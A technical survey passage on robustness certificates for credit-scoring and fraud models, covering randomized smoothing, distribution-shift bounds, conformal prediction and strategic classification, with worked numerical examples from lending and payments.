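Discrete smoothing replaces values at random instead of shifting them. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) used it in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* to certify decisions against a limited number of changed columns, whatever the size of each change. Suppose the noise flips each yes/no field with probability 0.2. If an applicant changes one field, the probability that a copy shows her new value rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a factor of four. In the worst case, every disagreeing copy shows the new value, so a disagreeing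 share of 10% grows to 40% and the decision still stands. A certificate for one changed field needs p above 87.5%. For two fields, the factor is 16 and p must exceed 96.9%. With 1,000 agreeing copies, p is high enough to cover four changed fields.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that for more complicated noise, the calculation groups the noisy copies whose probability changes by the same factor, then solves a linear program over the groups. This is practical when there are few groups.

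Flipping every field with the same probability destroys a lot of information when most fields are "no". In a record with 100 yes/no columns and ten "yes" values, a flip probability of 0.2 on average adds 18 false "yes" values and deletes two real ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses separate probabilities for adding and deleting a "yes". If the probability of adding one were 0.01, the same record would gain about one false "yes" on average. The time to calculate the certificate does not depend on the number of columns or categories. Bojchevski and colleagues tested the method on graph neural networks, not on credit models.

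An applicant can't change some fields, such as her credit-bureau record. Adding noise to those fields lowers the model's accuracy and protects only against changes she can't make. The lender can instead add noise only to the fields she could misstate, and the certificate then covers errors in those fields only.

### Numbers and categories together

Separate certificates for numerical and categorical changes do not guarantee that a decision is safe when both kinds of change occur together. Suppose p is 90%, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 on income and a flip probability of 0.2 on one yes/no field. The decision is safe if income alone moves by 0.3, because the radius is 0.32. It is also safe if the field alone changes, because at least 60% of copies would still agree. But if the applicant changes both, agreement can fall below 30%, because both changes can make the same disagreeing copies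 more likely.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly calculates the joint worst case for numerical and categorical changes. The method orders the noisy copies by how much more likely the combined change makes them, then finds a single cut-off that matches the observed vote. With a linear model on the Adult census data, it certified correct predictions for over 30% of cases at a numerical radius of up to 1.9 if no category changed, but certified nothing beyond 0.75 if two categories could change.

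The extra calculation takes less than a second per case, but running the model on the noisy copies can take much longer. For a safety filter that reads images and text, processing 10,000 noisy copies took about 156 seconds when only the image could change. Covering a range of joint changes to the image and text took about 500 seconds with the default settings.

### Noisy copies that break the rules

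Noise can also produce impossible records. Discarding these copies and counting votes only among the rest can give a false certificate, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. Suppose nine in ten copies are invalid and 90% of the remaining copies lead to approval. The usual formula, with p = 0.9, gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25. That radius may be false because valid copies that lead to approval make up only 9% of all copies, and the share discarded can change as the record changes.

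The safe calculation counts the discarded copies too. It uses the general formula

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where p₁ is the share of all copies that are valid and receive the winning decision, and p₂ is the share that are valid and receive the other one. Here the shares are 9% and 1%, so the radius is 0.12, before any allowance for sampling error.

Discarding copies is harmless if the valid records form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two valid records is also valid. The rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts gives a convex set, but a rule that a mortgage must be either zero or at least £25,000 does not, because the amounts in between are invalid. The developer can instead repair invalid copies by a fixed rule. The repair then counts as part of the model, so the ordinary formula remains valid.

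### Exact votes for one-question trees

Some models are simple enough to smooth without sampling. Horváth and colleagues use ensembles of decision stumps, which are decision trees with one split each. They group the stumps by column. Because the noise is independent across columns, they can calculate the exact probability of every total score.

Suppose the lender approves when two columns' contributions add up to more than 1. Under noise, the income stumps give 0.6 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 otherwise, while the debt stumps give 0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 otherwise. Only 0.6 + 0.7 exceeds 1, so the probability of approval is exactly 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which gives a radius of 0.15 at σ = 0.25. This certificate holds with certainty, as an exact tree proof does, and the number of samples no longer limits the radius. Each calculation took less than a thousandth of a second on a digit-recognition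 task.

Horváth and colleagues add no noise to the categorical columns. For each one, they find the change that would move the score furthest towards the wrong decision. If up to k columns may change, they add up the k largest of these effects and recalculate the vote with the score shifted by that total. The resulting certificate covers numerical and categorical changes together.

The test used a public credit data set with 13 categorical and 7 numerical columns. The table gives balanced certified accuracy, the average of the certified accuracies for high-risk and low-risk customers. The figures in brackets are averages over five splits of the data.

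| Categories changed | No numerical change | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% (65.3%) | 67.3% (62.1%) | 57.1% (53.3%) |
| 1 | 52.7% (48.2%) | 41.7% (42.1%) | 37.1% (35.4%) |
| 2 | 29.3% (29.8%) | 23.8% (24.5%) | 16.8% (18.7%) |

The averages are the safer guide, and average accuracy on unaltered records is almost nine points below the headline result. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score 50% in every cell, but with one changed category the average is below that even when the numerical values stay the same. The test may be too harsh for a real lender, since the change can be in any of the 13 columns, including ones an applicant may not control. But the certificates are much better at covering wrong numbers than wrong categories.

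The method's speed also depends on each stump using only one column. It can't handle ordinary boosted-tree models, in which a single tree may use both income and debt.

### More columns, smaller changes

The formula for the radius doesn't include the number of columns, d. But *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the radius has to be divided by √d to get a guarantee against separate changes in every column. The same is true for Lipschitz-bounded networks. A radius of 0.95 therefore allows a change of up to 0.55 in each of 3 columns, but only 0.07 in each of the 188 columns of the expanded Lending Club data.

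A different kind of noise doesn't remove this limit. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of noise that treats every column alike and independently. They measured changes by an ℓₚ norm, which gives more weight to the largest single change as p rises. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to

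1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

When only the largest change counts, this becomes 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

Even the ordinary straight-line radius has a limit that depends on d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit, derived by Wu and colleagues, of 5/√d times a length that depends on the noise and the vote. With Gaussian noise, that length grows roughly as σ√d, so the radius need not shrink if the model can tolerate the same σ in every column. If the model can tolerate only a fixed total amount of noise, the radius falls as columns are added. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can withstand more noise before their content disappears. But extra columns in a loan application may not repeat information the way extra pixels do.

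The shape of the decision region also matters. Suppose a fraud model accepts a payment only if every column is within its normal range, and noise independently pushes each column out of range 5% of the time. With 5 columns, 77% of the noisy copies of a normal payment pass. With 20, only 36% pass, so the smoothed model blocks the payment. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) likewise finds that the largest certifiable radius falls with dimension when the decision region is bounded. A lender that adds noise to three self-reported columns instead of all 188 avoids most of this problem.

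### Cheaper certificates that are right on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a quick check called a proxy certificate. The proxy runs the model on one noisy copy of the record and certifies the decision if the model's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred representative records and chooses a value high enough that the proxy rarely certifies a record that the full certificate rejects. The method is related to conformal prediction and does not require data on repayment outcomes.

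The developer chooses a tolerance, such as 5%, but has to apply a stricter limit to the calibration records because a customer's record may already contain a change when the proxy sees it. For a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = 2.7%

With 500 calibration records, this allows at most 12 wrong approvals. At a radius of 0.75, the limit falls below 0.1%, and 500 records are too few to establish a rate that low.

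On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images, using 2,000 model runs per image. The proxy certified 56.1% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. The measured error was 2.3%. When full smoothing rechecked the images the proxy rejected, the certified share rose to 72.4%, at an average of 829 runs per image.

The proxy does not keep the full certificate's guarantee for each individual customer. Its 5% tolerance applies to the share of all cases in which it approves a decision that an alteration has flipped. Since the proxy approves only 56% of cases, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. The errors may also be concentrated in one group. If 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, the proxy could wrongly certify all of them and stay well within its tolerance. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate for a particular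 set can exceed 5%. It also assumes that future unaltered records come from the same population as the calibration data. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where some error is tolerable, for example to monitor a system or to decide which cases need the full certificate.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies the model once for a whole population. It draws a random sample of inputs and runs a local robustness check on each. The sample is large enough to form an ε-net, meaning it contains at least one member of every group of a specified kind that makes up more than a share ε of the population. The necessary sample size doesn't depend on the number of columns or the type of model.

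Suppose a lender draws 688 applicants at random and proves that the decision for each one is stable. If more than 1% of the population had unstable decisions, the chance of drawing none of them would be less than one in a thousand. The lender can therefore be 99.9% confident that at least 99% of such applicants have stable decisions. The arithmetic is the same as for noisy copies that all agree, but the draws are different applicants instead of altered versions of one.

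The lender would need a separate local check to find out whether a new applicant belongs to the stable 99%. As with the proxy, the exceptions could include every fraudulent payment. A payment firm could sample only frauds, but the card-fraud data contains fewer than 500 of them. Even if the firm proved that the model's decisions on all of them were stable, it could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that no more than about 1.4% of decisions on future frauds would be unstable, provided those frauds resemble the past ones.

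## Guarantees when the population changes

A lender tests a model on past applicants and uses it on future ones, who may have different incomes or default more often. A shift certificate gives an upper limit on the model's average loss that holds for every population in a set of possible populations, called the ambiguity set. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate.

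Write P for the population that supplied the test data, D for a distance between populations and ρ for the largest distance allowed. The worst-case expected loss is

max over all populations Q with D(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[loss]

where E_Q is the average over Q. A valid certificate is any number that this maximum can't exceed. How useful that number is depends mainly on the choice of distance and on the size of ρ.

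### Total variation and rare events

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If 2% of borrowers default in P and 7% in Q, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.05. For any loss between 0 and 1,

E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + TV(P, Q)

This certificate needs only the model's average loss on P. But the allowance is a share of the whole population, so it can be very large compared with the frequency of a rare event. With a default rate of 2% and an allowance of 0.05, the certificate allows for a default rate as high as 7%. Suppose a lender earns 4% on each repaid loan and loses 60% of each defaulted loan. It makes a profit of 2.7% of the amount lent at a 2% default rate but loses 0.5% at 7%, so the lender can't determine from the certificate whether it will make money.

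Fraud is an even harder case because it is rare. Suppose 0.17% of card payments are fraudulent, and thieves replace every fraud the model detects with a new kind that it misses. At most 0.17% of payments have changed, so the total variation is at most 0.0017. A certificate that allows for a total variation of 0.002 could guarantee more than 99% accuracy even if the model missed every fraud. A payment firm would need a separate certificate for fraudulent payments.

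### Hellinger distance and black-box models

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities p and q that the two populations give to each record:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√p − √q)² )

It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no records in common. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use it to build a certificate that needs only the mean and variance of the model's loss on P and a maximum possible loss. The model can be a neural network, a boosted-tree model or a vendor's secret formula. For an error rate e, the bound is

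e + 2√(t(1 − t)) × √(e(1 − e)) + t(1 − 2e), where t = ρ²(2 − ρ²)

The table gives the bounds for models with error rates of 2% and 20%, without allowing for sampling error in the test data.

| Hellinger distance allowed | Worst case from 2% errors | Worst case from 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 32.4% |
| 0.2 | 17.1% | 46.2% |
| 0.3 | 29.1% | 60.5% |

At a distance of 0.3, the bound for the weaker model is worse than tossing a coin, so it is vacuous.

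Some populations reach these limits. If the error rate rises from 2% to 7% and nothing else changes, the Hellinger distance is 0.089, and the bound at that distance is exactly 7%. For other shifts, the bound is much higher than the true error rate. Suppose a lender with a 2% error rate enters a new market, where 5% of applicants are of a kind that was absent from the earlier data and that the model always misclassifies. The true error rate is 6.9%. The Hellinger distance is 0.16 and the bound is 12.9%, because the certificate must cover every shift of that size.

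Weber and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they randomly changed the mix of classes in image and review data 100,000 times. The bounds held, but the actual errors were clearly lower than the worst case, partly because random changes rarely produce it.

A certificate for AUC has to allow for a larger distance because each comparison involves one defaulter and one good borrower, and both groups may have shifted. If each group shifts by 0.1, the certificate must allow for a distance of 0.14.

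### Wasserstein distance

Total variation and Hellinger distance do not depend on how far apart two records are. Suppose every salary on file is a multiple of £100, and a new payroll rule lowers each one by £1. No old salary appears in the new data, so both distances equal 1, their maximum, although the applicants' finances have barely changed.

Wasserstein distance handles this case better. It pairs each record z in P with a record z′ in Q and charges a cost c(z, z′) for the move:

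W(P, Q) = min over all pairings of the average c(z, z′)

If the cost is the change in pounds, the payroll rule has a Wasserstein distance of £1.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turn the search over populations into a separate calculation for each record. They set a price γ for each unit of movement. For each record z₀, they find the altered record z with the highest loss after paying for the move:

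φ(z₀) = max over z of [ loss(z) − γ c(z, z₀) ]

The worst-case expected loss is then at most

γρ + the average of φ over P

for any price, and the best price gives the exact answer.

Suppose a model's loss rises by 0.1 for each standard deviation that income falls, and the shift is measured by the average squared change in income. Let ρ be 0.04, which allows everyone's income to fall by 0.2 standard deviations. For this loss, the most harmful change to a record adds 0.01/(4γ) to φ, so the average loss can rise by at most 0.04γ + 0.0025/γ. Setting γ to 1 gives a bound of 0.0425. Setting it to 0.25 gives 0.02, which equals the true worst case of 0.1 × 0.2.

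The calculation is easy here because the loss is a straight line. In general, the penalty for changing a record must be at least as large as the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, so that the search for the worst record has a single peak that simple hill climbing can find. A high penalty corresponds to a small ρ, so Sinha and colleagues can certify only small to moderate shifts. They prove that the search is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps. The method also doesn't suit boosted trees, the models that lenders use most, because their scores themselves jump at every threshold.

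The bound for the full population also needs a margin for sampling error, and this margin grows with the number of model parameters. Sinha and colleagues left it out of their plots and warn that it may make the bounds too large for security-critical use. Weber and colleagues compared the two approaches on small networks and artificial data, and found that the certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew.

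Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the smoothness condition by adding random noise to each record before the model sees it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a shift of Wasserstein distance ε can change the randomised model's accuracy by at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Take σ = 0.25 and incomes with a standard deviation of £20,000. An average change of £200 can then cost up to 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, £2,000 up to 15.9 points and £10,000 up to 68 points. More noise tightens the limit, at the usual cost in accuracy.

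The model needs only one noisy copy per record, while ordinary randomised smoothing needs thousands. In tests on small photographs, a certificate based on 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. But the guarantee concerns accuracy over the whole population, and an applicant who submits the same form twice could get two different decisions. The limit on movement is also an average, so a limit of £200 could allow 1% of applicants to misstate their income by £20,000 if everyone else is honest.

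As originally tested, both Wasserstein methods have a more serious weakness for lending. They assign an infinite transport cost to changing a record's outcome, so the ambiguity set contains only populations with the same overall default rate as before. The set therefore excludes any recession that raises that rate, however large ρ is.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about individual outcomes instead of average loss. For each applicant it produces a set of possible outcomes, such as {repay} or {repay, default}, that contains the true one at a chosen rate. That rate is the coverage. Split conformal prediction, the standard version in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), works with any model:

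1. Set aside n calibration cases with known outcomes that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its actual outcome. Surprising outcomes get high scores.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

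With 999 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.3. If the model gives a new applicant a 4% chance of default, "repay" scores 0.04 and "default" scores 0.96. Only "repay" is within the threshold, so her set is {repay}. If the model instead gives her a 50% chance, both outcomes score 0.5, which is above the threshold, so her set is empty.

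The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 cases, old and new, is equally likely. The score of the new applicant's true outcome is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Her set contains the true outcome whenever that rank is 900 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes or neither.

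The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. For a particular sample of 999, the true coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%.

### Covering the rare class

Overall coverage, like accuracy, can be high even when the prediction sets miss every fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, a sample of 999 payments contains about two frauds, so legitimate payments determine the 900th smallest score, which is the threshold. If the model gives most of them a high probability of being legitimate, the threshold might be 0.01. A set then includes "fraud" only if the model gives that label a probability of at least 99%. A fraud for which that probability is 95% gets an empty set, and one for which it is 0.5% gets {legitimate}. If the probability never reaches 99% for any fraud, the sets miss every fraud and still reach 90% coverage overall.

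Class-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes this by setting a separate threshold for each outcome. The threshold for "fraud" comes only from past frauds, so the prediction set contains "fraud" for at least 90% of fraudulent payments if future frauds resemble past ones.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared a single threshold with separate thresholds on 15 data sets, with a coverage target of 90%. In the Taiwanese card data, where 22% of cases are defaults, the single threshold covered 57.7% of defaults and separate thresholds covered 90.3%. The most extreme result was in the truck data, where 1.7% of cases are failures. With boosted-tree models, separate thresholds raised coverage of those failures from 0.8% to 89.8%. Across all the data sets, they raised average coverage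 of the rarer class from 30.5% to 92.2%.

The improvement requires more human review. Singh and colleagues send a case to a reviewer whenever its prediction set contains both outcomes or neither, and separate thresholds raised the share of such cases from 12.5% to 38.3%. A lender might manage that for large loans, but a card issuer could not review a third of its payments.

Most warnings can also be false even when coverage of fraud is high. In a million payments with the same fraud rate, 90% coverage would put "fraud" in the sets of 1,530 of the 1,700 frauds. If 5% of legitimate payments also had "fraud" in their sets, there would be 49,915 false warnings, and about 3% of all warnings would be correct.

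Separate thresholds need enough examples of the rare class. For a 90% target, the calibration data must contain at least nine frauds, because with eight the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. A 99% target requires at least 99 frauds, or about 58,000 payments at a fraud rate of 0.17%. These are minimums, and Singh and colleagues recommend smoothing the threshold or pooling similar classes when there are fewer than 50 examples. For very rare classes, *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee on a weighted average of the classes' coverage rates instead of on each rate.

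### Reweighting for a new mix of applicants

A lender's new applicants often aren't exchangeable with its old ones. Under covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes while the chance of default for any given applicant stays the same. Suppose half of a lender's calibration cases are first-time borrowers, and a threshold of 0.4 covers 85% of them and 95% of repeat borrowers, or 90% overall. If the lender launches an app and first-time borrowers grow to 80% of applicants, coverage falls to 87%.

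Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction for this situation in 2019. Each calibration case x gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of meeting such a case in the old and new populations. First-time borrowers get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and repeat borrowers 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The threshold is then the smallest score at which the cases at or below it hold 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new applicant's own weight, which the method treats as if it had an infinitely high score. In this example the threshold rises above 0.4 until coverage in the new mix is back at 90%.

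A lender doesn't know the weights, but it can estimate them without repayment outcomes by training a second model to distinguish new applications from old ones and converting that model's odds into weights. If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Reweighting also can't help with people who are missing from the old data. If the lender has never lent to gig workers, p(x) is zero for them and no finite weight exists.

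Without correct weights, the lender can still limit the damage. If old and new cases are independent and the total variation between their populations is at most δ, split conformal prediction keeps a coverage of at least 90% − δ. With δ = 0.05, coverage stays above 85%. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved a more general result in 2023. If calibration case i has a fixed share wᵢ of the total weight, then

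coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the total variation between the scores in their original order and the scores after swapping case i with the new one. A lender can reduce the loss by giving more weight to recent cases if they resemble new ones more closely. But it can't calculate dᵢ without knowing the new population. And as with accuracy, an overall loss of five points is large enough to contain every fraud.

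### Time series

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, updates the target after each outcome instead of modelling the shift. Write αₜ for the error rate that the method uses on day t, and let errₜ be 1 if that day's set missed the true value and 0 otherwise. The next day's rate is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

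The long-run error rate approaches 10% for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. After T days, it differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the limit on the gap between average coverage and the target is 18 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1.8 points after 10,000. For a trading firm, 10,000 trading days is about 40 years, though actual coverage usually gets close to the target much sooner. Gibbs and Candès applied the method to forecasts of daily stock-market volatility. Its coverage stayed close to 90% even in periods when the coverage from a fixed threshold drifted away from that level.

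The guarantee does not apply to any particular day. If repeated misses push αₜ below zero, the method returns an interval that contains every possible value, which cannot miss but is no use to a trader.

Credit models also lack the fast feedback that the method needs. A trading firm knows each day's volatility by the next day, while a lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. By then it has made thousands more decisions with the old threshold. Singh and colleagues recommend online updating when the data drift, but they did not test it on their credit and fraud data.

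### A stress test with added noise

In *The Price of Greenwashing*, Bose and Bouraoui (2026) used conformal intervals to look for companies that understate their carbon emissions. They trained a boosted-tree model to predict the emissions that US companies reported from financial data such as total assets and capital spending. They then set separate margins for small, medium and large companies, with a coverage target of 95%. To test robustness, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the financial data of companies held back from training.

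| Noise added | Average prediction error (million tonnes) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.4 | 93.75% |
| 10% | 14.6 | 93.75% |
| 25% | 15.5 | 93.75% |

In Bose and Bouraoui's formulas, the margins are fixed for each size class: 5.6 million tonnes either way for small companies, 55 million for medium ones and 271 million for large ones. Noise could change a company's margin only by moving the company into another class, so the formulas don't support their conclusion that the method widened its margins in response to the noise.

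A simpler explanation is that the margins were already wide enough to absorb the extra error, which averaged about two million tonnes. They are so wide that they would rarely expose a false report. A large company could report zero emissions and stay inside its interval unless the model predicted more than 271 million tonnes, while average emissions in the training data were 15.6 million.

The test was also small. Judging from the coverage rates for the three size classes, it included 64 companies, and the intervals covered 60 of them. With so few companies, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%.

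Adding noise to inputs doesn't reproduce a change in the population. All the emissions data came from 2023, and the link between a company's finances and its emissions stayed the same throughout. A carbon tax or a switch to cleaner power would change that link. The intervals also cover reported rather than actual emissions, so if most companies understate their emissions, the model will learn to predict understated figures.

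### Why unlabelled data can't reveal concept shift

Lenders can compare new applications with old ones as soon as they arrive, and many drift monitors do this. Such a comparison can detect covariate shift but can't rule out concept shift. Two versions of next year could have exactly the same applications and scores, but with 2% of approved borrowers defaulting in one and 20% in the other. Until the outcomes arrive, the lender's data are identical in both versions, so no analysis of those data can distinguish them.

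Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a general version of this result for fraud decisions. Suppose a firm knows all current scores and all past outcomes that have arrived, but assumes nothing about how outcomes change. For any set of payments it approves automatically, its data are equally consistent with none being fraudulent and with all being fraudulent. No certificate based on those data can therefore guarantee a fraud rate below 100% for those payments.

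Deng gets around this by requiring the firm to state how fast it thinks risk can change. The firm investigates a random sample of payments, waits for the results and approves a group of payments automatically only if

upper limit from the audits + L × average age of the audits ≤ permitted fraud rate

where L is the largest change in the fraud rate that the firm allows for per month. Suppose the permitted rate is 1% and 1,000 audits found no fraud. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the upper limit is 0.69%. If the audits are two months old on average and L is 0.1 percentage points, the total is 0.89% and the firm can automate. If they are four months old, the total is 1.09% and it can't.

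If the firm sets L too low, the guarantee weakens by a known amount. For example, if the fraud rate can rise by 0.5 points a month instead of the assumed 0.1, two-month-old audits would guarantee a limit of 1.8% instead of 1%. The limit also applies to the number of payments rather than their value, so 1% of payments could account for a much larger share of the money.

In tests with simulated audits, this method automated 84.4% of decisions on the IEEE-CIS online payment data and 67.4% on the European card-fraud data. People reviewed 24.1% and 46.0% of cases, respectively, including audits of automated decisions. These results assume no drift (L = 0). Allowing for any drift would make automation harder to justify.

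### The size of the next shift

Every shift certificate needs a limit such as ρ, δ or L, and past data can't prove that the next shift will stay within it. Even measuring a past shift is hard. Weber and colleagues can calculate the Hellinger distance when only the default rate changes, but they say estimating it for realistic data is largely an open problem.

A lender could instead rely on experience. Suppose it has measured 39 quarterly shifts. If those shifts and the next one were exchangeable, the next would have a 1 in 40 chance of being the largest of the 40, by the same ranking argument that supports conformal prediction. But exchangeability fails when a financial crisis or a new kind of fraud makes the next quarter unlike the earlier ones. Past shifts also can't include the changes that a new model will cause when people respond to it.

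It is therefore more honest to treat the limit as a policy choice, as Deng does. A lender can calculate how large a shift its model could absorb before losses become unacceptable, then judge whether a shift that large is plausible. In the earlier example, the lender would lose money once the default rate passed 6.25%. A rise from 2% to 6.25% is a total variation of 0.0425, which the lender can compare with the shifts in past recessions.

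### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All of these methods lag behind the current population because outcomes take time to observe. If a lender counts a loan as bad when the borrower defaults within 12 months, its newest complete calibration data describe people who applied a year ago. Counting recent loans as good because they have not yet defaulted would make the model look safer than it is. Card fraud is discovered faster, but disputes and investigations still take time, and the newest kinds of fraud have the fewest confirmed cases.

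A lender never observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 21 of those 700 default, a rate of 3%. The other 300 could all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2.1% to 32.1%. Making more loans to the kinds of borrowers already approved would not narrow this range much.

A conformal guarantee based only on past borrowers covers only people like those the lender approved. If the lender later relaxes its threshold, the guarantee doesn't extend to the newly approved group. Reweighting can't fix this if the old rule rejected everyone in that group, because the lender has no outcomes to reweight. Even if the lender approved a few, a loan officer may have chosen them for reasons not on file, such as a reassuring interview, so they may be safer than rejected applicants with the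 same records.

The reliable remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would reject. To estimate their default rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the lender needs 738 such loans by Hoeffding's inequality. If the loans are £5,000 each, 20% of the borrowers default and the lender loses 60% of each bad loan, the defaults cost about £440,000. At 4% interest, the good loans earn back about £120,000. The lender must then wait a year for the outcomes, and the result applies only to the applicants it would have rejected at the start of that year.

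## Guarantees when people respond to the model

A lender can partly predict the shift its own model will cause, which it can't do for a recession. Applicants change their data when approval is worth more to them than the money and effort the change takes. If the lender roughly knows what they stand to gain and what each change takes, it can predict their response and choose its rule accordingly.

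### A game between the lender and its applicants

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues described this situation as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2015). The lender moves first and publishes a rule f, where f(x) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant whose true record is x then submits the record x′ that maximises

v f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where v is the value of approval to her and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. If every approved record would cost more than v to reach, she submits her true record. The lender wants its decision on the submitted record to match the right decision for the true one as often as possible.

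The positive guarantee applies when manipulation costs are separable. In the simplest case, each record has a level, and the cost of moving to a higher level is the difference between the two. The best rule is then a cut-off on the level, which an algorithm can quickly estimate from past records with known outcomes. With high probability, the estimated rule's accuracy after manipulation is within a small margin of the best that any rule could achieve against the same applicants. Even the best achievable accuracy can be poor if applicants can easily manipulate their records.

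The guarantee assumes that the lender knows the cost function, that no one has manipulated the lender's past records, and that every applicant knows the rule and acts in her own interest. It also assumes that changing a record never changes whether the applicant will repay.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, computing even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, including when the lender already knows the right decision for every person. Approving one more type of record can help qualified applicants who are close to it, but it also gives unqualified applicants a new target, and these effects interact across records. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves, in polynomial time unless a widely held conjecture is false.

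### Moving the cut-off, and who pays for it

Suppose the right decision is to approve everyone with a true credit score of at least 600. Applicants can buy points at £10 each, for example by paying a firm to make their file look better, and approval is worth £200 to them, so they will buy up to 20 points. If the published cut-off is 600, everyone with a true score of at least 580 gets a loan. If the lender raises the cut-off to 620, only people with a true score of at least 600 will pay to reach it, so the lender makes the right decision for every applicant.

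However, a qualified applicant with a true score of 610 now has to spend £100 on manipulation or be refused. Smitha Milli and colleagues called this kind of cost social burden in 2019. It is the average cost that qualified applicants must pay to be approved:

B(f) = E[ min over x′ with f(x′) = 1 of c(x, x′) | x is qualified ]

If 100 of 1,000 qualified applicants have scores spread evenly between 600 and 620, they need an average of £100 each to reach the new cut-off. The social burden is therefore £10 per qualified applicant, up from zero with the original cut-off. Milli and colleagues showed that a lender that protects its accuracy in this way generally increases the social burden, and that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

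For example, some applicants might pay £20 a point because they have less time or worse advice. They would buy at most ten points, so the new cut-off excludes those with true scores between 600 and 610, although they are qualified. The rule still treats equal submitted scores equally, so a certificate of individual fairness would not reveal the problem.

The new cut-off also works only if everyone is willing to buy points. Suppose half of the applicants never do, and each point of the score range contains 0.5% of all applicants. With a cut-off of 600, the lender wrongly approves buyers with true scores between 580 and 600, who make up 5% of applicants. With a cut-off of 620, it wrongly refuses non-buyers with scores between 600 and 620, also 5%. Any cut-off in between produces both kinds of error, and they still total 5%, so the lender can only change which applicants are misjudged.

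### When the change is a real improvement

If each extra point instead reflects a real fall in risk, such as from paying off a debt, the lender should leave the cut-off at 600. Applicants between 580 and 600 would then raise their scores to 600 and become good borrowers. With a cut-off of 620, reaching it would cost them more than approval is worth, so they would not improve and the lender would lose them as customers.

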